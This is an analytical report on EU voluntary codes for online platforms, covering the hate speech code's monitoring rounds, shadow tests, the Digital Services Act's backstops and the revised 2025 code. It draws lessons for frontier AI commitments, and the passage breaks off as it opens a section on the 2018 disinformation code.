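# Voluntary codes monitored by regulators: the record of the EU's platform codes and what it predicts for frontier AI commitments

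## How a voluntary code with a monitoring regulator works

A voluntary code is a published set of commitments that companies choose to sign, with no penalty written into the code itself. Since 2016 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has agreed codes on illegal hate speech and on disinformation with online platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Twitter (now X). The Commission checked, or had outside organisations check, whether the companies kept their promises. The EU's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) later backed both codes with binding law.

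Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, have since made promises similar in form. Some are pledges to governments, and others are part of a code of practice under the EU's AI Act, a law that the Commission has been able to enforce against these companies since August 2026. The platform codes are about a decade old, long enough to see what companies do with promises that a regulator monitors.

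### Five parts of a code

Five questions are enough to describe a voluntary code monitored by a regulator: who writes the commitments, who signs them, what is measured, who measures it, and what happens when a company does not meet its commitments.

Signatories and the regulator usually share authorship of a voluntary code to some degree. The European Commission describes the 2022 disinformation code as the work of its signatories and says it does not endorse the text. Yet the Commission had published detailed guidance a year earlier on what it expected, and it judged that the finished code met those expectations. Griffin (2024), in *Codes of Conduct in the Digital Services Act*, the fullest legal study of these instruments, argues that private actors draft the codes, though the Commission may well shape their content.

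Signatories can also commit to only part of a code. Each signatory to the disinformation code chooses which commitments to take on, so readers can learn little from a long list of signatories unless they know what each one signed.

Codes differ most in what they measure. The simplest measure is the removal rate, the share of reported items that a platform took down. It doesn't show how much hate speech went unreported. Reporting indicators are a broader category of figures or descriptions of what a company did, such as the number of fake accounts it closed. A structural indicator measures the problem itself, such as how common disinformation is on a service. Regulators would most like to have this kind of measure, but someone must sample the service and decide what counts as disinformation to produce it. Counts of company actions are much easier to collect, but the company controls them.

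Whoever measures compliance faces a trade-off between access and independence. A company has all the data but also an interest in the result. Outside organisations can run a monitoring round, a fixed period in which they report content to platforms and record the response, but they see only what any user sees. An auditor may get inside access, but the company under audit usually pays the auditor.

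The mildest consequence of failing to meet a commitment is an embarrassing figure in a public report. The most severe is a penalty under a legal backstop, a binding duty that applies whether or not a company signs the code.

The recitals of the European Union's *Audiovisual Media Services Directive* (2018), a law on television and video-sharing services, describe a legislative backstop as an important success factor for compliance with codes. They also call for specific targets, independent monitoring and effective enforcement. They give no figures to support this view, which draws on experience with audiovisual media, so it is better read as the EU's working theory than as a finding, and the platform codes are a harder test of it.

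### Self-regulation, co-regulation and binding law

In self-regulation, as the 2018 directive describes it, companies and other private bodies adopt common guidelines for themselves and are responsible for developing, monitoring and enforcing them. Co-regulation adds a legal link to the state. The European Parliament, the Council and the Commission defined it in their *Interinstitutional Agreement on Better Law-Making* (2003) as a mechanism in which a legislative act sets objectives and entrusts recognised parties in the field with reaching them. Under the 2018 directive's looser description, the public authority shares the regulatory role, for example by recognising or auditing a scheme, and the state should be able to step in if the scheme misses its objectives. Binding law applies to companies whether or not they sign up to it.

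Co-regulation differs from self-regulation in having a law behind it, but a government can put heavy pressure on companies without one. The hate speech code of 2016 and the first disinformation code of 2018 were both formally self-regulation. Vander Maelen, a legal scholar who compares codes across EU digital law, relays reports that the Commission obtained the hate speech code under threat of statutory regulation and that the process systematically excluded civil society groups. Stakeholders called the 2018 code a "government-initiated" instrument. The DSA moved the codes into co-regulation.

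In the 2003 agreement, the three institutions undertook not to use either method where fundamental rights or important political options are at stake. The codes on hate speech and disinformation are in tension with that restriction because they bear directly on freedom of expression. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, later objected that the draft successor agreement omitted a compliance check that the 2003 text had provided for these non-legislative methods.

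### Why companies sign

A company that signs a code takes on work and invites scrutiny, and part of what it gets in return is a better reputation. Some companies take credit for joining a code and then do little. Griffin calls this "bluewashing" and sees the risk as greatest for codes that no auditor examines.

Influence over the text is probably worth more. A company that helps draft a code can steer the commitments towards things it already does. This influence may outlast the code. Griffin draws on Lauren Edelman's work on "legal endogeneity", in which courts interpret a vague legal duty according to practices the industry has already developed. If that happens with the DSA, the platforms that helped write the codes will also have influenced how courts interpret the law.

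Then there is the threat of legislation, a motive that economists have studied in the case of pollution. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled agreements between regulators and polluters in which a possible law in the background induces firms to take part. A simple version of the logic fits in one line. Let $C_L$ be the cost to a company if the law passes, $p$ the probability that it passes when there is no agreement, and $C_V$ the cost of the voluntary agreement. A company that cares only about expected cost, and believes that the agreement will head off the law, accepts when

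$$C_V \le p \cdot C_L$$

Suppose a law would cost a company €100 million and has a 30% chance of passing. The company will accept a code that costs it up to €30 million, but no more. A regulator that wants more from the company has to make the law more likely or harsher, or find a cheaper way for the company to achieve the same result. Segerson and Miceli see this last option as an advantage of voluntary agreements, because flexibility can lower the cost of compliance.

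Companies can lower $p$ by lobbying against a law, or by doing a little early on so that a law looks less urgent. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models the lobbying, with $p$ determined by a contest between a green lobby and a polluter lobby. In that model, an agreement that improves welfare still always emerges, and it is more efficient than the pollution quota the legislature would otherwise impose. This result is encouraging for voluntary codes, but the model is about reducing a quantity of pollution. Disinformation has no agreed unit, and a regulator who cannot tell whether a company has kept its commitments cannot easily decide when to carry out the threat.

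There is good testimony that the threat of legislation behind the platform codes was real. Vander Maelen's account of the 2016 code supports this, and Griffin describes the early codes as responses to European politicians who demanded voluntary action and threatened stricter law otherwise. Under the 2003 agreement, the threat was official policy, as the Commission was to consider proposing legislation if companies failed to observe their own codes.

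Once the law exists, signing a code no longer helps a very large platform avoid regulation, because the DSA's general duty to reduce risks applies whatever the platform signs. The platform instead compares the effort of following the code with the effort of proving its compliance another way. Each extra commitment is also one more promise that an auditor may find broken, which gives the platform a reason to sign fewer of them.

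### Why regulators accept a voluntary text

The usual argument for codes is speed. Griffin concedes that negotiating a code with many signatories is slow, but it is much faster than the years of intergovernmental bargaining that a law like the DSA requires, and the parties can revise a code when the technology changes. Griffin also says that the DSA's negotiators were in a hurry, and that by promising future codes they could show action while postponing arguments over standards they lacked the time or political will to settle.

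Regulators also know less than the companies do. A platform's staff know how its recommendation system ranks posts and what a change would cost, while an official drafting a statute has to guess or ask them. The Council of Europe, in *Self- and Co-regulation*, acknowledged that firms such as Google and Facebook might at first sight be better placed to police their own services, but held that the state must keep legislative and punitive powers.

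The third consideration is specific to speech. Much disinformation is lawful, and a law requiring its removal would conflict with freedom of expression. Interface's *Soft Law, Hard Risks?* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, lists the ability to cover legal but harmful content as a strength of codes, including content the law has never clearly defined. This reason applies less to the hate speech code, which was a way to get existing law applied faster to speech that is already illegal.

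Griffin objects that if a code effectively binds the largest platforms, then companies and unelected officials have made rules about contested lawful speech in informal negotiations, without a legislature. Interface adds that the Commission both helps create the codes and later judges how well they perform, and that no independent body reviews whether the result is fair or adequate. Both objections concern legitimacy, so they would apply even if the codes worked perfectly.

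A regulator that insists on strong monitoring from the start may also end up with very few codes to monitor. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, provides for codes and sets strict requirements for monitoring them. Almost five years after the law began to apply, Vander Maelen counted only two approved transnational codes. Some code developers had given up midway or near the end, and the monitoring requirements were a particular source of frustration.

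### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population.

Under Article 34 of the DSA, a very large platform must identify and assess the systemic risks that arise from its service at least once a year, and also before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The DSA gives no definition of systemic risk. It lists four groups instead:

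- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

Illegal hate speech belongs under illegal content. Hermanns (2025), in *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*, connects disinformation with the risks to civic discourse and elections. (The AI Act uses the same phrase, systemic risk, for large-scale harms from the most capable models, and has its own rules on codes.)

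Article 35 requires the platform to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found, such as changes to the design of the service, content moderation and recommendation systems. The article also lists cooperation with other platforms through codes of conduct, but as an option that measures "may include".

Under Article 45, the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, must encourage and facilitate voluntary codes. Where a significant systemic risk concerns several very large platforms, the Commission may invite them to help draw up a code with specific commitments and regular reporting. The Commission and the Board must aim for codes with clear objectives and key performance indicators, monitor whether the codes achieve those objectives, and publish their conclusions. If signatories systematically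 fail to comply, the two bodies may "invite" them to take the necessary action, which is the strongest sanction in Article 45.

The auditing rule in Article 37 has more force. At least once a year, a very large platform must pay for an independent audit of its compliance with the DSA's duties and with any commitments it has made under a code of conduct on systemic risks. The auditor cannot have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous twelve months, and its fee cannot depend on the outcome. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Any opinion other than positive comes with recommendations, and the platform has one month to adopt a report that either explains how it will carry them out or justifies why it will not. Article 42 requires the platform to publish both reports within three months of receiving the audit, though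 it may remove confidential material.

What adherence to a code is worth legally depends largely on Recital 104. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law; they guide interpretation and create no duties of their own. Recital 104 makes three points:

- adherence to a code, and compliance with it, may count as an appropriate measure against risk;
- taking part in a code and implementing it does not in itself create a presumption that the platform complies with the DSA;
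- refusing the Commission's invitation to take part, without a proper explanation, could count against a platform when the Commission decides whether it has broken the law.

Suppose a very large platform has signed a commitment to label political advertisements and then stops labelling them. The auditor should notice and issue an opinion that is less than positive, which the public should be able to read some months later. But the Commission cannot fine the platform for breaking the code. Under Article 73, the Commission can adopt a decision of non-compliance only for breaches of the DSA itself, of interim measures, or of commitments "made binding", which are promises that a company offers during an investigation and that the Commission turns into legal obligations by decision. An ordinary code commitment is none of these, so to fine the platform the Commission would have to show that, without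 the labels, its measures against electoral risks no longer satisfy Article 35.

If it succeeds, Article 74 allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or €6 billion for a company with a turnover of €100 billion. Periodic penalty payments can reach 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. The platform must also draw up an action plan, which under Article 75 may include a commitment to join a code.

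Griffin concludes from these provisions that participation is "all but inescapable" for very large platforms. Interface takes the slightly more guarded view that refusal is not necessarily a breach, but that a platform that stays out must explain how it will otherwise meet its duties, and risks proceedings and fines. The text of the DSA supports the more guarded reading. The Commission can penalise a platform in connection with a code only after judging whether it complies with Article 35, which is vague enough to leave the Commission wide discretion. The strength of this backstop therefore depends on how willing the Commission is to use it.

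### Timeline, 2016 to 2026

The dates for the DSA's entry into force, first designations and full application come from European Sources Online, and those for the main stages of the disinformation code up to February 2025 come from the European Commission.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | The Commission and online platforms agree a code of conduct on illegal hate speech; seven monitoring rounds follow, up to 2022 |
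| 2018 | Signatories agree the first Code of Practice on Disinformation |
| May 2021 | The Commission publishes guidance for a stronger disinformation code |
| 16 June 2022 | 34 signatories present the strengthened disinformation code |
| 16 November 2022 | The DSA enters into force |
| 25 April 2023 | The Commission designates the first very large platforms |
| May 2023 | Twitter withdraws from the disinformation code |
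| July 2023 | AI companies make voluntary commitments at the White House |
| 17 February 2024 | The DSA begins to apply to all online intermediaries in the EU |
| May 2024 | AI companies make safety commitments at the Seoul summit |
| January 2025 | A revised hate speech code becomes a code of conduct under the DSA |
| 13 February 2025 | The Commission and the Board endorse the disinformation code's integration into the DSA |
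| 1 July 2025 | The disinformation code takes effect as a DSA code of conduct |
| July 2025 | The Commission publishes the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice |
| August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models begins |

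## The hate speech code: seven monitoring rounds from 2016 to 2022 and a new test in 2025

In May 2016 the European Commission presented a code of conduct on illegal hate speech that it had agreed with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. The law behind it, a 2008 EU Framework Decision, already required member states to criminalise public incitement to violence or hatred against people because of their race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. The code added a promise about how quickly the companies would deal with such posts once reported, and the Commission tested that promise seven times between late 2016 and spring 2022.

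### What the companies promised

The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2016), a factsheet on the first test, lists the main commitments:

- to have clear processes for reviewing notices of illegal hate speech, and rules that prohibit incitement to violence and hateful conduct;
- to have dedicated teams check each valid notice against the company's own rules and, where necessary, against national hate speech law;
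- to review the majority of valid notices in less than 24 hours, and to remove or block the content if necessary.

Only the last commitment contains a number, and it is fairly undemanding. A company could have met the deadline by reviewing 51% of notices within a day and rejecting them all. The code set no target for removals, although the Commission published a removal rate from the first round onwards.

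The European Commission's *The EU Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* records that more companies joined later: Instagram, Snapchat and Dailymotion in 2018, Jeuxvideo.com in 2019, TikTok in 2020, LinkedIn in 2021, and Rakuten Viber and Twitch in 2022.

### How a monitoring round worked

The method came from Germany. Michalon (2025), in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*, traces it to a German government task force with Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, for which the organisation jugendschutz.net tested how the platforms handled reports in 2016 and early 2017. The Commission drew on that experience when it designed its own test in October 2016. A round went as follows:

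1. The Commission chose a period of about six weeks. It gave the companies a broad timeframe and kept the exact dates to itself.
2. Organisations in many member states, mostly charities and campaign groups with a few public bodies, looked for posts that they considered illegal under their national hate speech law.
3. They reported a post through the tool that any user has, without revealing who they were.
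4. If the platform did not respond, an organisation with "trusted flagger" status could report the post again through a special channel. Platforms give this status to selected expert groups.
5. The organisations recorded whether and how soon the platform assessed the notice, whether it removed the post, and whether it sent feedback.
6. The Commission collected the records and published a factsheet.

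Twelve organisations took part in the first round and 36 in the seventh. They chose what to look for and how many notices to send, so the sample was never random. Microsoft, one of the four founding signatories, received no notices in any of the seven rounds, so nobody tested whether it kept its promise.

### The results

The figures come from seven European Commission factsheets. The first factsheet and those from 2017, 2018 and 2019 share a title, and the three from 2020, 2021 and 2022 are called *Countering illegal hate speech online*.

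| Round | Test period | Notices | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | October–November 2016 | 600 | 40% | 28.2% |
| 2 | March–May 2017 | 2,575 | 51.4% | 59.1% |
| 3 | November–December 2017 | 2,982 | 81.7% | 70% |
| 4 | November–December 2018 | 4,392 | 88.9% | 71.7% |
| 5 | November–December 2019 | 4,364 | 90.4% | 71% |
| 6 | March–April 2021 | 4,543 | 81% | 62.5% |
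| 7 | March–May 2022 | 3,634 | 64.4% | 63.6% |

The Commission usually labels a round by its publication date, so the "2020" peak in its later documents is based on posts that the organisations reported in late 2019.

Averages conceal large differences between companies. In 2022 YouTube removed 90.4% of the posts reported to it, Facebook 69.1%, TikTok 60.2%, Instagram 58.4% and Twitter 45.4%. Twitter did not reach 50% in any round. The European Commission wrote in 2020 that Twitter was "not in target" on removals, although the code set no removal target.

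From the third round on, every company the Commission scored met the target of reviewing a majority of notices within a day. Companies could become much slower and still comply. By 2022, the average share of notices reviewed within a day had fallen 26 percentage points from its peak, but every scored company still met the target, including Twitter with 54.3%.

### What a removal rate can and cannot show

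Suppose organisations send 100 notices to each of two hypothetical platforms, and in each batch 80 of the reported posts are illegal and 20 are offensive but lawful.

| | Illegal posts removed (of 80) | Lawful posts removed (of 20) | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform A | 64 | 6 | 70% |
| Platform B | 50 | 20 | 70% |

Platform A is better at both halves of the job. It finds more of the illegal posts and leaves most of the lawful ones alone, but the two removal rates are identical. In general, if $q$ is the share of reported posts that are illegal, $s$ the share of those that the platform removes, and $w$ the share of lawful posts that it wrongly removes, then the removal rate is

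$$R = q\,s + (1-q)\,w$$

The monitoring rounds measured $R$ and none of the three quantities on the right.

Now suppose that the organisations return to Platform A a year later with a batch of 60 illegal and 40 lawful posts. The platform still removes 80% of the illegal posts (48) and 30% of the lawful ones (12). Its overall removal rate is now 60%, and anyone reading only that figure would conclude that the platform had got worse.

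The rate is also the same whether Platform A hosts a thousand illegal posts or a million, because the organisations sample what they happen to find. The European Commission stated in its methodological notes that the figures do not represent the prevalence of hate speech. The rate also misses most wrongful removals, because reporters send in only posts they believe are illegal. A joke or a news report that an automated filter deletes by mistake never enters the sample.

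In the real rounds, the reporting organisations judged legality themselves, and the companies sometimes disagreed. In 2022 Facebook disputed 15.5% of the cases it received, Instagram 16.4% and YouTube 3%. If Facebook was right about every disputed case and left all of those posts up, it removed about 82% of the illegal posts reported to it, rather than 69%. Even then, it neither disputed nor removed roughly 15% of all the posts reported to it.

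The law also varied between countries. A third of the notices in the 2019 round concerned hatred based on sexual orientation, which the Framework Decision does not list, so whether those posts were illegal depended on national laws that go further than the EU's.

### Why the figures rose

The rise in removals between the first and second rounds was not simply the result of a change in which organisations reported. The second round had more than four times as many notices as the first, from 24 countries instead of nine, but a few organisations allow a cleaner comparison because they were the only ones reporting from their country in both rounds. Italy's anti-discrimination office, UNAR, sent 110 notices in 2016, and the platforms removed 3.6% of the posts. About six months later it sent 197, and the platforms removed 81.7%. In Austria, the removal rate for posts reported by the organisation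 ZARA rose from 11.4% to 76.1%.

The platforms changed how they handled notices, the organisations changed how they wrote them, or both. The European Commission credited the companies with better reporting systems and staff training, and by the third round they had also taken on more reviewers. The Commission added that cooperation with the companies led organisations to send higher-quality notices. Organisations that learn what a platform accepts will report more of it, which raises the removal rate without any change in how the platform treats everyone else's reports.

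Another possible explanation is the threat of legislation behind the code, which Fortune's *Social Media Companies are Speeding up the Removal of Online Hate Speech* (2018), a Reuters report, mentioned alongside the third round's figures. Germany went beyond threats and enacted the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which required large social networks to remove manifestly unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint and allowed fines of up to €50 million. The justice ministry published a draft in March 2017, parliament passed the law in June, and it took effect in October, with a transition period until January 2018.

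Most of the rise in removals came before NetzDG, between the first and second rounds, which suggests that the law did not cause the rise. Companies may have been acting in anticipation, since the draft law appeared a few days before the second round began, but they would have had to act very fast.

The figures by country also suggest that the German law alone does not explain the rise in removals. The removal rate for posts reported from Germany rose from 52.0% in the first round to 80.1% in the second and 100% in the third, then fell to 87.6% in the fourth. The 100% figure, from late 2017, is based on 45 notices. Between the second and third rounds, the rate rose from 17.2% to 73.8% in Spain and from 20% to 69.6% in Ireland, and neither country had a law like Germany's. German notices did not pull up the European average either, since their share of the sample fell from almost 30% in the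 first round to under 2% in the third.

NetzDG is a much better explanation for the gain in speed. The share of notices reviewed within 24 hours rose from 51.4% to 81.7% between spring and late 2017, when companies were preparing for a law with a 24-hour deadline. A company that hires reviewers and builds a faster queue for Germany can use both elsewhere, so progress in Spain or Ireland could also be partly due to the German law. The code probably accounts for a good part of the early rise in removals, but without a comparable group of companies that faced the code and not the law, nobody can tell how much it contributed to the later gain in speed.

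The threat of an EU law seems less important after that point. In January 2018 Věra Jourová, the EU's justice commissioner, said that further legislation was "not likely", according to The Brussels Times' *Fight against illegal hate speech shows improvement*. Yet the platforms got faster again in the next two rounds and the removal rate stayed the same, though by then the German law applied in full.

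### Why they fell

The removal rate fell from 71% in late 2019 to 62.5% in early 2021 partly because of a change in who reported posts. In the 2019 round, a single Lithuanian group, the National LGBT Rights Organisation, sent 1,002 of the 4,364 notices, and the platforms removed 94.1% of the posts reported from Lithuania. In 2021 the group sent 260 notices.

Without the Lithuanian notices, the removal rate was about 70% in 2018, 64% in 2019 and 61% in 2021. On this calculation, the decline was more gradual than in the headline figures and began before 2020, but a single group's notices hid it. The company figures fit this reading, because among the four companies that received the most notices, removals fell at YouTube, Twitter and Instagram between 2018 and 2019 and rose only at Facebook.

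The share of notices sent to each platform also changed. Facebook, which had the highest removal rate of the big platforms in 2019, received 54% of the notices that year and 40% in 2021. The company figures give an average removal rate of about 69% for 2019, slightly below the published 71%. If every company had kept its 2019 rate, the change in shares alone would have lowered that average to about 64%. Changing only the companies' removal rates and keeping the 2019 shares lowers it to about 63%. The data are not sufficient to determine how much each change contributed.

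Organisations also used the trusted flagger channel less, for 29% of notices in 2021 against 42% in 2019. In 2019 the removal rate for notices sent through that channel was 16.2 percentage points higher than for other notices, so the smaller share would lower the average removal rate by about two points. These effects overlap, and adding them together would overstate the total. Still, the European Commission's press release *EU Code of Conduct against online hate speech* (2022) says that the common method makes results comparable over time. That is too confident, because the sample changed.

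The slowdown in 2022 is harder to explain away. Every large platform except TikTok was slower than the year before. The share of notices reviewed within a day fell from 81.8% to 54.3% at Twitter and from 81.5% to 63.8% at Facebook. Weighting each company's 2022 figure by its share of notices in 2021 still gives an average of about 64%, so a change in the mix of platforms did not cause the slowdown. The share of notices that waited between two days and a week rose from 8.1% to 21.5%.

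Several causes are plausible. Michalon reports that organisations running their own tests in 2020 and 2021 thought the pandemic and the disinformation that came with it had distracted the platforms from hate speech. Jourová and her colleague Didier Reynders asked the companies to devote sufficient resources to the code, which implies that they suspected cuts. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter cannot be responsible. The sale closed in October, a month before the Commission published the results, but the test had ended in May.

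The platforms may also have had less reason to perform after the Commission proposed the DSA in December 2020, because a law was then coming whatever they did. Both later rounds fell after that date. On the other hand, the Commission told the companies that their record under the code would be a benchmark under the DSA, which ought to have made them more careful. The fall in speed is consistent with companies relaxing once a code can no longer prevent legislation, but it is weak evidence for this because it is a single decline with several possible causes.

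### How platforms behaved when no official test was running

Organisations that took part in the rounds suspected that platforms tried harder during them. In Michalon's surveys, they gave the official reports 2.70 out of 5 in 2019 and 2.74 in 2022 for how accurately the reports reflected the platforms' normal behaviour. One participant said that at the companies' European headquarters "No one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" during a test. INACH, the International Network Against Cyber Hate, which coordinated much of the reporting, complained in 2017 that companies knew when the exercise would happen and who was involved. A Commission official conceded to Michalon that companies probably knew when a round was under way, but did not accept that this changed how they treated hate speech.

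From 2018, groups of these organisations also ran their own tests without telling the platforms, most of them with EU funding. In the unannounced tests run by one project, sCAN, platforms removed a smaller share of posts within 24 hours than in the official rounds, with few exceptions.

*First Shadow Monitoring Report 2021* (Feijoo and Berecz, 2021) describes a test that began five days after the sixth official round ended. Five organisations reported 658 posts, and platforms removed 60.5% of them, a negligible difference from the 62.8% removed in the same countries during the official round. The share reviewed within 24 hours was almost 13 percentage points lower. Results for individual platforms and countries varied a good deal in both directions. Among the increases, Twitter's removal rate was about ten points higher than in the official round, and Hungary's rose from 36.1% to 59.3%.

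The most striking case came a year later, when *Final Shadow Monitoring Report 2022* (Schoorl and Feijoo, 2022) compared an unannounced test in May and June with the official round that had just finished. Facebook, Twitter and Instagram removed about the same share of posts in both, and TikTok removed somewhat more in the unannounced test. YouTube removed 91.9% in the official round and 36.8% in the unannounced test. The unannounced test had 269 notices across five platforms, so YouTube's figure probably rests on a few dozen at most, but a gap of 55 points is too wide to dismiss as noise. The gap also casts doubt on YouTube's record official score in 2022, up from 58.8% the year before.

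The same test put YouTube's share of notices reviewed within 24 hours at zero. This can't be literally true, since YouTube removed more than a third of the posts. YouTube sent the reporting organisations no response, and they had no other way to know whether anyone had looked at their notices.

In a longer project, SafeNet, INACH and 21 other organisations reported continuously from January 2023, with between 1,700 and 7,200 cases per platform. Michalon finds that most companies fell well short of the code's standard in 2023 and 2024. Continuous reporting avoids the problem of announced test periods, but these figures are from after the last official round and might partly reflect a further decline.

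These tests show that platforms were usually faster during official rounds, and that in 2022 YouTube also removed far more during them, but they don't show whether this was deliberate. A company with a rough idea of the dates could have gamed the rounds by putting extra reviewers on shift, detecting the sudden burst of reports, or moving notices from known organisations to the front of the queue. No test by outsiders can distinguish these tactics from other explanations, such as a difference in the posts reported. The evidence does justify treating the official speed figures as closer to the best a platform could do than to what an ordinary user would get.

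The official rounds themselves recorded another disadvantage for ordinary users. The gap in removal rates between trusted flaggers and ordinary users shrank to 4.8 percentage points in 2018, then widened to 25.4 points in 2022. Some of the trusted flaggers' notices concerned posts that had stayed up after an anonymous report, so the flaggers' cases were, if anything, harder. During the 2022 unannounced test, Instagram sent INACH and the French organisation LICRA automatic replies to some ordinary reports, saying it had too many reports to review the post.

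### The free-expression critique

The free-expression objection is that the code moves decisions about speech from courts to companies. In most legal systems, a judge hears the speaker before deciding whether a post is criminal incitement. Under the 2016 code, a company's staff check the post against the company's own rules first and consult the law only where necessary, so they can delete it without anyone deciding that it is illegal. In the text they agreed with the European Commission, the companies describe themselves as "taking the lead" against illegal hate speech, which one would expect to be the state's job.

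A government that ordered the removal of lawful speech would have to defend the order in court, but if it persuades a company to remove the speech under the company's terms of service, there is no order to challenge. Kuczerawy, one of several legal scholars Michalon cites on this point, asked in the title of a 2017 essay whether the code was "state interference by proxy". The digital rights groups EDRi and Access Now withdrew from the Commission's talks with the industry in 2016 in protest at being excluded from the drafting.

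The code's incentives also favored removal. The 24-hour deadline encouraged quick decisions, and the Commission praised companies for higher removal rates. No round counted the lawful posts that platforms had taken down, so Platform B in the invented example above, which deletes every lawful post anyone complains about, would have received the same score as Platform A.

The Commission replied that it wanted companies to remove only illegal speech and did not expect a removal rate of 100%. It called the 2018 removal rate of 72% satisfactory because some of the posts might not have been illegal. Jourová told reporters that "In case of doubt the content should remain", and an official with her acknowledged that some notices probably concerned borderline material.

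In 2018 platforms removed 85.5% of posts that called for murder or violence and 58.5% of posts that used defamatory words or pictures. The Commission inferred from these figures that reviewers were assessing content "scrupulously and with full regard to protected speech".

The difference suggests that reviewers were not deleting everything they received. It is much weaker evidence about protected speech, because an expert organisation considered every post in the sample illegal. A platform whose rules prioritise violent threats would produce the same difference even if it deleted large amounts of lawful speech elsewhere. The gap had also narrowed by 2022, when the figures were 69.6% and 59.1%, almost entirely because platforms removed fewer of the most violent posts. If a wide gap was a sign of careful review in 2018, the narrower gap in 2022 should have worried the Commission, as should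 the drop in removals.

On balance, the critics are right that the code moved decisions about legality to private companies and that nobody measured how much lawful speech was lost. The loss could have been small, since platforms left more than a quarter of the reported posts online even in the year with the highest removal rate.

### The revised code of 2025

After the poor results of 2022, the Commission stopped running official rounds for three years. In March 2023 it opened negotiations with the companies to revise the code in line with the DSA. It then cancelled that year's round and gave the money to INACH for an unannounced test, and did the same in 2024. INACH's *Monitoring Report 2023* (2023) and *2024 Monitoring Report* (2024) record the cancellations. The Commission told Michalon that it had cancelled the rounds because of the revision. Someone at one of the reporting organisations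 said the Commission did not want to put extra pressure on companies while negotiating with them. The organisations repeatedly asked to join the negotiations, but the Commission kept them out, as it had in 2016.

On 20 January 2025 the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services endorsed the revised hate speech code as a DSA code of conduct. It has 12 signatories, seven of them very large platforms subject to the DSA's annual audits.

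The revised code kept the main test but defined it more precisely. According to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026), signatories commit to review within 24 hours at least 50% of the notices they receive from "monitoring reporters", which are non-profit or public bodies with expertise in illegal hate speech. A test can last no more than six weeks. The companies' 2016 promise covered valid notices in general. The threshold is no higher than before, even though the platforms' average had exceeded it in every round since the second.

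Companies gained new ways to contest the results. *Something Old, Something New*, an academic commentary, describes a mechanism for settling disputes over whether a post is legal, and rules for suspending reporters whose findings the platforms dispute to a considerable extent. Some protection against careless reporting is reasonable, because the earlier rounds had no check on the organisations' legal judgement. But under the suspension rules, a platform's objections can also help to remove a reporter who is testing it.

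The first exercise ran from early November to mid-December 2025, and the Commission published the results on 10 April 2026. All the signatories agreed to take part, but only five services received relevant notices: Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The Commission concluded that these platforms had kept their commitment to review most notices within 24 hours and that overall they gave systematic feedback.

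All of them except X regarded a significant share of the cases as disputed or errors. Many of the errors apparently arose because reporters had used the wrong channel. According to the *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026) by INACH, which coordinated the exercise, the confusion arose because some organisations reported as normal users, others through a button for content that is illegal under the DSA, and others through special partner channels.

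INACH's own figures make one company look worse than the Commission's summary does. They cover more than 2,000 cases but leave out two organisations' data. The removal rates here are for notices that organisations sent as normal users.

| Platform | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 82.2% | 39.2% |
| TikTok | 76.9% | 61.6% |
| Facebook | 72.3% | 60.4% |
| X | 55.0% | about 53% |
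| YouTube | 19.9% | 26.9% |

On these numbers YouTube missed the 50% target by a wide margin, whereas the Commission says that the platforms involved met it. The most likely explanation is that the two sides count different notices. INACH treats 74% of its notices to YouTube as unreviewed because it received no sign that they were assessed. If a platform can exclude notices that came through the wrong channel, its review rate can be much higher. For example, a platform that receives 100 notices, reviews 20 within a day and classifies 65 of the others as errors has reviewed 20% of all the notices within a day, but 57% of those that still count.

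Removal has also become harder to define. Organisations in Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands found that X often blocked a post in their country but left it visible elsewhere, and that Meta often reduced a post's visibility instead of deleting it. In Malta, the platforms removed nothing in Maltese, even when reporters supplied translations.

Platforms can also assess notices quickly, the only thing for which the revised code sets a number, and still take very little action. INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, which presents the Slovak organisation digiQ's monitoring during 2025, found that TikTok took a median of half an hour to assess digiQ's notices and left nearly 80% of the content online. Facebook took a median of 41 days over illegal content that digiQ reported through the ordinary DSA mechanism. Platforms removed more than 85% of the illegal content reported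 through the special channels for expert organisations. INACH found the opposite at Meta during the official exercise, where Facebook removed only 35.5% of the posts reported through its partner channel and Instagram 17.4%. The two tests differ in country, period and probably in the posts reported, but nothing in either explains the contradiction.

The Commission says that the method has changed too much to compare the 2025 results with those of earlier rounds. Electron Libre's *Online hate moderation* describes a slight decline in the removal rate, from roughly 64% in 2022 to 60.6% in 2025. But the new exercise relies on the DSA's reporting mechanism, and platforms now classify cases as disputed or mistaken, so the lower rate could reflect changes in how platforms handle reports, how they receive them or how cases are counted.

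INACH finds considerable improvement on nearly every indicator from 2024 to 2025. But the 2024 test was unannounced. Platforms may have improved after the code became part of the DSA, or they may once again have done better in a test they knew about.

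## The 2018 disinformation code: commitments without common measures

The first Code of Practice on Disinformation, which platforms and advertising associations signed in October 2018, set no numerical targets, and the companies reported on their own compliance. The hate speech code had one numerical target, a 24-hour deadline, and outside organisations tested whether platforms met it. Sending test notices would not have helped much under the disinformation code, because most disinformation is lawful and the companies had not promised to remove it.

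### How the industry wrote the code

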